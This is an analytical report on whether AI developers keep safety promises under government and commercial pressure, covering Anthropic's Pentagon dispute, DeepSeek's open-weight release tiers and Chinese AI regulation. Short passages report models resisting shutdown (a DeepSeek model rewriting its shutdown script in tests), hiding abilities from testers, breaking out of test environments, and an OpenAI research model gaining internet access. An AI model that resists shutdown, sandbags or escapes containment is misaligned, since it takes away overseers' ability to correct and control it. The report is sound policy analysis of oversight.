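Chinese officials may also restrict foreign sales. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party mentions reports that Beijing considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Permission to keep selling abroad would be valuable to a developer that earns money there, and officials could make it depend on safety tests or use it to reward loyalty.

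### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the clearest test of the government's hold over an AI developer came from a defence contract. Anthropic signed the contract in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

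In February 2026 Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, these two exceptions had not yet slowed the military's adoption of its models. According to the company, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label never before applied to an American company. The company said the department also threatened to force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry.

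After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 4 March the company received a letter confirming the designation. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation affected customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had gone much further and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

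The courts have since split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he made under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which left restrictions on Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

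Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value of $200 million. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market filing in October warned of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and of customers who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has reason to stress the damage while suing over the designation and to list every risk while selling shares, so the true cost may be lower.

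Even so, Anthropic kept a promise after the consequences became clear, which is better evidence of its sincerity than the promise alone. It could do so partly because most of its customers were outside the military. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

The dispute also shows which promises a military customer is likely to oppose. According to Reuters, the appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Officers who fear this will see some safeguards as defects in a product they have bought. They have no similar reason to object when a developer tests whether its models could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and they should welcome promises to protect models from theft. Defence contracts therefore put far more pressure on limits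 to the government's own use than on promises about misuse by others.

Other developers have seen the penalty Anthropic faced. A developer that wants government work can avoid it by never promising such limits, and outsiders would then have no broken promise to cite.

### Land, loans and foreign capital

The US government can also offer developers land and finance. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them, and the order provided for loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for such projects, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

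Withdrawing these supplies would be slow. A developer with a signed lease can go to court, and an agency that evicted it would be left with a half-finished building. Refusing the next permit or loan would be easier. But the programme's stated purpose is to build quickly, so the officials who run it have little reason to delay a developer to enforce a safety promise.

Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Abu Dhabi's MGX is one of the Gulf funds invested in OpenAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs G42. Abu Dhabi has no regulatory power over an American company's releases, so it could punish a broken safety commitment mainly by refusing to invest again. It is unlikely to do so unless the breach threatens its investment,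 because it stands to gain from the company's growth.

G42 is in a different position because its own government backs it, but it needs American export licences for its most advanced chips. In 2024 it reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. This suggests that a foreign supplier can get a state-linked developer to accept burdensome conditions when the developer has nowhere else to buy. The US government used its power for its own security, but the same licences could in principle require safety tests.

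In Europe, Mistral shows how a government's hopes for a company can affect the rules that company has to follow. In November 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral at the time, and the company had argued against strict rules for such models. The three governments did not get all they wanted, since the final Act includes binding duties for the most capable models. France had to bargain with other countries and the European Parliament, which had no similar stake in Mistral's success.

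### How much hold Beijing has

The joint House report asserts in its foreword that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". It comes from politicians who want to build an American alternative to Chinese models, so its claims need checking. According to the foreword, leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Company records confirm support from state funds and state-owned shareholders at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Luong documents cheap power and subsidised use, though that evidence comes from another body that serves Congress.

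ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says that the state has invested hundreds of billions in chip hardware but has "only started to dip its toe into lab support". That claim is harder to defend for DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, whose second funding round included 28.5 billion yuan of state money. But private and corporate investors still supplied almost three-quarters of the round.

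State money does not amount to control. WireScreen found that none of five leading independent developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Z.ai) began as a state-owned company. MiniMax's founder controls it through shares with extra votes, and government bodies hold 4.9% of Z.ai. Tencent, a private company that builds its own models, has invested in all five, so they may worry about Tencent at least as much as about a city investment fund.

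Chinese developers also compete hard. Stanford researchers listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations that openly publish strong models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. Baidu's chief executive had long defended closed models, but the company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under pressure from rivals. Beijing wants an open-source ecosystem with international influence, but leading companies are now turning to closed models because they need the revenue, according to ChinaTalk, and Manus has left China altogether.

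This kind of independence does not by itself make safety promises more believable, because a developer with close rivals loses more by delaying. A shortage of money makes that loss harder to absorb and may also push the developer toward state investors. One estimate cited by Luong found that China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion on equipment in 2025, although another estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion.

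Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to care how these companies behave. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very capable open-weight model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without such models. Officials therefore have a reason to allow their release, and also to prevent a scandal, because a Chinese model that caused a serious attack abroad would embarrass a government that wants to write the world's AI rules.

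So far Beijing has tolerated very open releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of open weights for a model as capable as Kimi K3. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials could have pressed the company through its state shareholders or its supply of chips. If they were worried, they either chose not to press it or tried and failed, and outsiders cannot tell which.

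## Published safety frameworks and whether developers keep to them

A published safety framework helps outsiders judge a developer only if the rules are precise enough that a violation would be clear and the developer discloses how it applied them.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is a useful test because the company has state investors and releases most of its models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. It cannot recall these models if they turn out to be dangerous, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the decision to release them.

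### DeepSeek's rules for releasing a model

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions. Loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves without human direction.

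DeepSeek treats a model's tendencies, as well as its abilities, as a source of danger. 刘 explains that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. It therefore plans to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

DeepSeek can release a model in two ways. It can run the model on its own servers, where people use it through a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software), or it can publish the weights. Each needs its own approval. For open weights, the company first compares the model with the strongest open model available at the time and with the leading closed models, then places it in one of three tiers:

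| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of it, and approval by the ethics committee |

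A red line is a level of risk that the company considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still be rated L3 for cyberattacks. This is sensible because an attacker needs only that skill.

DeepSeek also promises to test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its own servers, because these do not come with the download. In November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of an outside evaluator's tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the website would have greatly understated how often the downloaded model does this.

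A user with the weights can go further than removing the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. No such test appears in press accounts of DeepSeek's policy. Without one, the company could judge a model safe because it refuses to help, even though a competent attacker could remove the refusals in a few days.

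### What stays inside the company

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. It also considers major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

Some of these people will probably have spent months preparing the model they judge, and all of them work for a company that Liang Wenfeng controls. DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest by separating the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. The separation protects the test results better than it protects the decision, because an evaluator who finds a problem still has to convince a committee that includes product managers.

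The policy gives outsiders little to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, ChinaTechNews reports, and it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Press accounts describe no outside audit, no regular public report and no duty to notify a regulator when a model approaches a red line. The published text is only a summary, so the full policy may include some of these, but the public cannot hold DeepSeek to unpublished commitments.

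In its policy, DeepSeek promises that future model cards, the documents that accompany each release, will say which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. This is the policy's most useful promise for outsiders, because anyone can check whether the statement is there, and leaving it out would be a clear breach. But if an L3 release came with a confident statement, outsiders could not tell whether its margin was thin or wide.

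Other frameworks require more. One hosted by METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, has separate sections on independent external evaluators, public documentation and readiness for serious incidents. DeepSeek has done more than its policy seems to require by commissioning Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). But if that assessment was voluntary, DeepSeek could skip the next one without breaking a commitment.

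It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, the day after publication, the Shanghai news site Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) relied on copies that social media users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. Other outlets do not seem to have confirmed the removal, and ChinaTechNews later described the policy as if it were in force. DeepSeek may have removed the document to correct an error. But if it has withdrawn the policy, anyone who accuses it of a breach will first have to show that the promise still applied.

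Even if DeepSeek follows the policy exactly, keeping a model's weights private would be weak evidence that it puts safety first. An L3 model that fails the test for open release may still qualify for the website and API, where DeepSeek can charge for it. The company plans a stock-market listing, and selling exclusive access to its best model could well earn more than giving the model away. Keeping a finished flagship off its own servers too would be much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would be giving up revenue. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the policy allows DeepSeek to pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

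### Thresholds that move with rivals

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the same model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose in January the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skills, the best closed one scores 80 and a new DeepSeek model scores 70. The DeepSeek model is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. By July a rival has released an open model that scores 75. The DeepSeek model still scores 70, but it is now L1, and DeepSeek can release it after a standard assessment.

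The usual defence of this arrangement is that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. If criminals can already download a model that scores 75, withholding one that scores 70 protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. DeepSeek's policy includes a version of this argument, as it takes into account the benefits of open weights to people who defend computer networks.

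This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but it depends on the existing model being just as easy to obtain and use. A slightly weaker model that runs on a cheap computer could put an attack within reach of many more people. The argument also uses the rival's release as the baseline, although the rival may have been careless. Under a relative threshold, the strong open model released by the least cautious company determines how much scrutiny weaker models receive.

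Such a system could ratchet upwards if several developers used it and each treated the others' latest models as the standard. DeepSeek's policy partly protects against this by requiring a red-line analysis for any model that matches or overtakes the best open one, and the red lines are not supposed to move. But if the company that goes first has no red lines, DeepSeek can follow with a model just below that company's and never carry out the analysis.

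The threshold also lets governments influence DeepSeek's caution without asking it to relax anything. When Beijing allowed Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3, it may have raised the bar for open models and so reduced the scrutiny that DeepSeek must apply to its own. American companies can have the opposite effect by withholding models. According to ChinaTechNews, the closed comparison is with models accessible through an API. If DeepSeek leaves out very capable models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, its own models will reach L3 sooner.

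American frameworks have contained similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes harder to establish once a rival's model can do the same.

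OpenAI also argued for releasing gpt-oss by comparing a version it had retrained to be dangerous with open models from other developers, including DeepSeek. It concluded that a release would not add much to what people could already do in biology.

Like OpenAI, DeepSeek takes its rivals into account, but it does so in its ordinary thresholds, while OpenAI does so through a written exception to its usual rules. OpenAI promised to tell the public when it used the exception, whereas DeepSeek's thresholds loosen automatically when a rival releases a stronger model, and nobody has to announce it. A model card that named the two comparison models and gave the scores would largely solve this problem, because outsiders could then see whether a model was rated L1 because it was weak or because rivals had become stronger.

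The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks have already proved acceptable. This is safer than DeepSeek's approach, which compares its model's ability with that of the strongest open model, whether or not anyone has shown the open model to be safe.

### Red lines from Shanghai

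DeepSeek took its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI. Guancha reports that the analysis covers five red lines in the four risk areas. Each combines the source of the threat, the setting where the model operates and the ability that makes the harm possible. For example, an analyst might ask whether a person with little training (the threat), using a downloaded model (the setting), could get enough practical help to produce a pathogen (the ability).

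This method is harder to apply than a benchmark score, but it comes closer to measuring the harm people fear. A model's knowledge of chemistry is less dangerous in a monitored service that can ban users than in a copy running on a user's own computer.

The framework's first edition, in July 2025, also had yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where the developer can deploy it as usual and monitor it. If the model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control who uses it. If the model is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The zones don't depend on what competitors have done, so the model in the hacking example would stay in the same zone from January to July unless its setting or the threat changed.

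DeepSeek's policy therefore uses a relative test to decide which models to examine closely and the laboratory's fixed lines to decide what happens to them. A developer that followed the Shanghai framework alone would have to check every model against the yellow lines, including those that trail the best open model.

The laboratory also applies the framework to other companies' models and publishes the results. In its first report, also from July 2025, none of the models it tested had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Without more detailed work, the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February.

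These reports are some evidence that an institution close to the state can discuss severe risks. A government-backed laboratory wrote stricter rules than most Chinese companies have adopted, and it published its doubts about them. It had less to lose than a company would, because it does not depend on selling the models it tested. It also has no power to stop another developer's release. A company that adopts the red lines decides for itself how close its model is to them, and the laboratory's uncertainty about biology suggests that honest experts could differ by a whole zone when rating the same model.

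### A dropped pledge and two delays

The conduct of independent developers gives some idea of how well written rules hold up under competition. In September 2023 Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. This was among the firmest promises by any leading developer until February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

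Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. The argument may be correct, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made its original promise, and that promise was meant to hold despite competition.

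The company announced and explained the change, as the Seoul commitments require, so it did not break them. But it removed the strictest part of its own policy before that part required it to act. In terms of the earlier condition, keeping the promise had become more burdensome, and the company could apparently bear the loss of trust from dropping it openly.

Anthropic gave up this promise in the same month that it kept its limits on military use despite threats from the Pentagon. Those limits lost it government business but did not slow its research, and they may have attracted some customers and staff. A pause would have given its closest rivals an advantage. Anthropic's record suggests that whether a developer keeps a commitment depends at least as much on the kind of loss it faces as on the size of that loss, and that independence from the government does little to protect a developer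 from commercial pressure.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since then, postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time to improve safeguards, according to 刘. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 30 November Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. A delay of roughly two months puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race, but Anthropic chose the length itself and could have chosen not to delay at all.

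OpenAI went further in one respect by stopping work that had already begun. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August it had announced a separate two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.

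OpenAI's September pause shows that a commercial developer can stop its most valuable work when something goes wrong. But the pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI was responding to a containment failure in its own systems that it needed to fix anyway. It would be harder for the company to hold back a finished model that worked well, could earn billions and had crossed a threshold that the company could not bring it back below.

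Outsiders know of both delays mainly from the companies themselves. Neither company is impartial, and a developer that says it has slowed down for safety also implies that its next model is very capable. The claims are still more informative than a new policy, because employees and suppliers could contradict a company that falsely claimed to have paused.

Chinese developers have taken smaller steps in the same direction. Guancha reports that, because of the risks of open release, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks. If they work, such measures could protect people more than a short pause would, since nobody can add a filter to a model after millions of people have downloaded it. They would also be fairly easy to check by testing whether the published models are worse at hacking and whether retraining restores the skill.

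### Promises that few companies documented

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) later found published policies from 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

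State ties do not explain very well which companies published frameworks. State-linked G42 published one, while IBM and Samsung did not. Some companies that missed the deadline may have thought their models were too weak to need a framework, although the pledge made no such exception.

Companies that did publish frameworks were sometimes late. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It finished the revision in August, after releasing Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July.

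An older set of promises can be checked more systematically. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information, protecting model weights, enabling outsiders to report flaws and marking AI-generated content.

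*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) broke each commitment down into criteria and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers gave credit only for what they could see and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But a company could have disclosed something without helping a thief, such as which security standard it followed or whether it had been audited. The study is best read as a measure of how well outsiders could verify the promises two years after the first companies made them. Almost all of the companies were private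 and American, and on average outsiders could confirm only about half of what the rubric asked for.

Chinese developers have published much less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted 857 model releases by Chinese developers and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or under 4%. Only nine, about 1% of all the releases, had a result by launch day. The results for the other 22 came later, so the first people to download those models did not know what the tests had found.

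The 857 models must include many small ones and minor variants, and expecting a full report on each would be unreasonable. The reporting rate would probably be higher if the count included only each company's flagship model. Safety results also have some value when they are published late. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published safety results for it in a *Nature* article that September, after people had been running the model for eight months.

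Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for American developers, so the Chinese figures cannot show how large the gap is. American companies have also released models with late or missing safety reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before its model card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But most flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic have come with long reports on launch day, so a proper count would very likely favour the leading American companies.

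Observers disagree about whether the Chinese signatories reported on their own pledge in July 2025. The answer depends on whether CAICT's generic summaries count as reports. The AIIA text supports the sceptics' view that they do not, since it commits signatories to disclosure about each model, and a customer cannot learn what one model can do from a list of common industry practices.

A developer may test its models for risks without disclosing it. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao also say that Beijing's caution encourages companies to keep such information confidential. If so, state ties could make a developer look more careless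 than it is, and would leave anyone relying on its word unable to tell whether it is careful.

### What independence predicts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In earlier editions, a panel of outside experts assigned the grades from public documents and companies' survey answers, on the US university scale, where 4.0 is an A and zero is a fail. The table shows the index's Summer 2026 scores alongside those from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which awards up to 100 points for disclosure about matters such as training data, computing and use. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* assesses DeepSeek item by item.

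| Developer | FLI, Summer 2026 | Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Some known state ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | Defence contract, later in dispute |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | Defence contract; political backing for Stargate |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not scored | City government funds |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | Defence contract |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | State investors without votes; national AI fund |
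| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | State investment bank |

Private American companies hold the first two places in the FLI index, but another ranks below a Chinese company that has city government funding. Anthropic's and xAI's scores differ by about two points, while xAI's and DeepSeek's differ by less than a fifth of a point. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a developer would score well or poorly just from knowing that it is privately owned and American. Mistral came last, although France probably has less control over it than Beijing has over DeepSeek.

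FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek published its policy. The next edition of its index may well give DeepSeek a higher score for having one, even if the company's engineers test exactly as before. In its summer 2025 edition, FLI acknowledged that relying on published documents could count against Chinese developers, which have less of a tradition of self-governance and already work under binding AI rules. Laws in some other places now require frameworks, so publishing one will become a weaker sign of goodwill there too.

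A developer's score depends heavily on what an index measures. In the Stanford index, DeepSeek scored only three points below OpenAI and more than twice as high as xAI. DeepSeek is fairly open about how it builds its models, which helps researchers, but a detailed account of training does not show whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

The better argument for independence is that it lets a developer speak more freely. Anthropic made its dispute with the Pentagon public while it was still going on, and OpenAI described a failure of its own containment. A Chinese company that needs the CAC's permission to operate would take a much greater risk by contradicting officials in public or admitting that it had briefly lost control of a model. A developer's silence about failures is therefore mild evidence that there were none if it normally reports them, but very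 little evidence if its government discourages such reports.

Independence from the state is a much poorer guide to whether a developer will keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its rivals were not going to stop, and no government is known to have ordered the change. DeepSeek's promise is too new to have faced a similar test. The release of its next flagship model will be one, and the first thing to check is whether the model card contains the statement DeepSeek said it would include.

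## Laws and government orders behind the promises

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026, but neither company can change a law. If the law already requires what a developer promises, outsiders can rely on the regulator as well as the company, provided the regulator enforces the rule and the rule covers the danger they are worried about. China, California, the European Union and the US government have all made some kind of restraint legally binding, but to address quite different dangers.

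### How a chatbot gets approved in China

Chinese companies register their chatbots under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

Each company does much of the security testing itself. It follows a standard from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) that lists 31 risks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering those risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those it is asked. A separate set of 500 harmless questions tests whether the model refuses too much, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. The company sends its results, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC.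 That office tries out the model and passes the application to Beijing.

Nearly all 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and nine are forms of discrimination. Others include infringing copyright and revealing personal information. The list includes no test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, or whether it could resist being shut down, so a model could pass every test and still belong in DeepSeek's highest risk tier.

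The approval process can delay a launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

A company that breaks the measures can face penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If none of those laws applies, officials can issue a warning and order the company to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for the worst violations to 10 million yuan. DeepSeek raised more than 10,000 times that amount in its second funding round, so a suspension is a much greater threat to it than a fine.

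The measures have a large gap for open-weight models. Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including one from DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that the country's rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and open-source releases, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Officials therefore check the website but not the downloadable weights, even though a company can correct its website overnight and can't recall weights it has released. The experts also suggested "a more cautious approach" for frontier models. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) of open weights, which could close the gap.

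### Enforcement by campaign

The CAC often enforces its rules in short campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it had taken action against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included services that had never registered. Local offices also act on their own. In 2024 one in Chongqing made an AI writing service suspend text generation for 15 days after the service produced prohibited content.

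These figures suggest that officials do use their powers, and that thousands of products were breaking the rules before the campaign. Many were probably small apps. The CAC is not known to have suspended a leading developer's service because its model had a dangerous capability. Either no model has warranted it, or officials are more lenient with companies they want to succeed.

Enforcement campaigns make the chance of discovery uneven. Suppose a developer saves 100 by skipping a required check, and the penalty is 250. If the chance of discovery is 0.8 during a three-month campaign and 0.1 for the rest of the year, the expected penalty is 200 during the campaign and 25 afterwards. The developer would follow the rule for three months and ignore it for nine. But if officials spread the same effort evenly over the year, the chance of discovery would be 0.275 and the expected penalty about 69,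 so the developer would ignore the rule all year.

Campaigns can thus make sense when there are too few inspectors. They work better for content than for model releases, because a company can clean up its chatbot when inspectors arrive, but it can wait to publish a model's weights until between campaigns, and inspectors cannot undo the release later.

Even so, the power to stop a launch gives Chinese rules an advantage over voluntary pledges. A signatory to the Seoul commitments decides for itself whether its model is safe enough, while a Chinese company needs official permission to offer a public chatbot. Officials already have the staff, the test procedures and the companies' attention, so adding questions about biological weapons to the existing tests would be much easier than building a new system. Until then, registration is good evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden content but very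 weak evidence that it is safe in other ways.

Beijing's power probably extends beyond the written rules. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 openly an unacceptable risk. This is reasonable, but outsiders who rely on that inference are depending on the officials' priorities. Webster doubts that officials would restrict open models out of fear of dissidents, since the weights have built-in political limits and the Chinese internet is closely monitored. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger.

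### Which Chinese rules bind developers

Several other Chinese documents deal with more serious dangers, but most of them do not bind anyone yet.

| Document | Legal force | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding on public services | Security assessment, registration, content rules |
| Science and technology ethics-review measures, 2023 | Binding on organisations that do sensitive research | An ethics committee, and outside expert review of some high-risk projects |
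| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Law, but with no new duty for developers | State support for AI, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Cyberattacks, loss of control, weaknesses of open and closed models |
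| National standard on the safety of AI agents | Binding once issued | Basic safety requirements |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance, is the most detailed of these on severe risks. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The framework treats both closed and open releases as risky, because outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safeguards, while users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. It also describes promoting innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务), so regulators could cite the framework either to approve a model or to block it.

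In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework is not mandatory but regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. A developer that needs those regulators' approval has reason to take the framework seriously, but can't know in advance which parts they will insist on. If the developer ignores the rest, outsiders can't call that a breach.

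Chinese guidance sometimes becomes law. The 31 risks first appeared in a technical document in February 2024 and later became part of a national standard. AI agents may be next. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) commissions 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic safety requirements for agents.

Courts could also give the guidance some force. China's Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion that makes providers of AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that ignored a danger described in a state framework would probably find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But someone would first have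 to suffer harm, sue and prove the cause. That process is slow, and it is nearly impossible for victims who never learn which model their attacker used.

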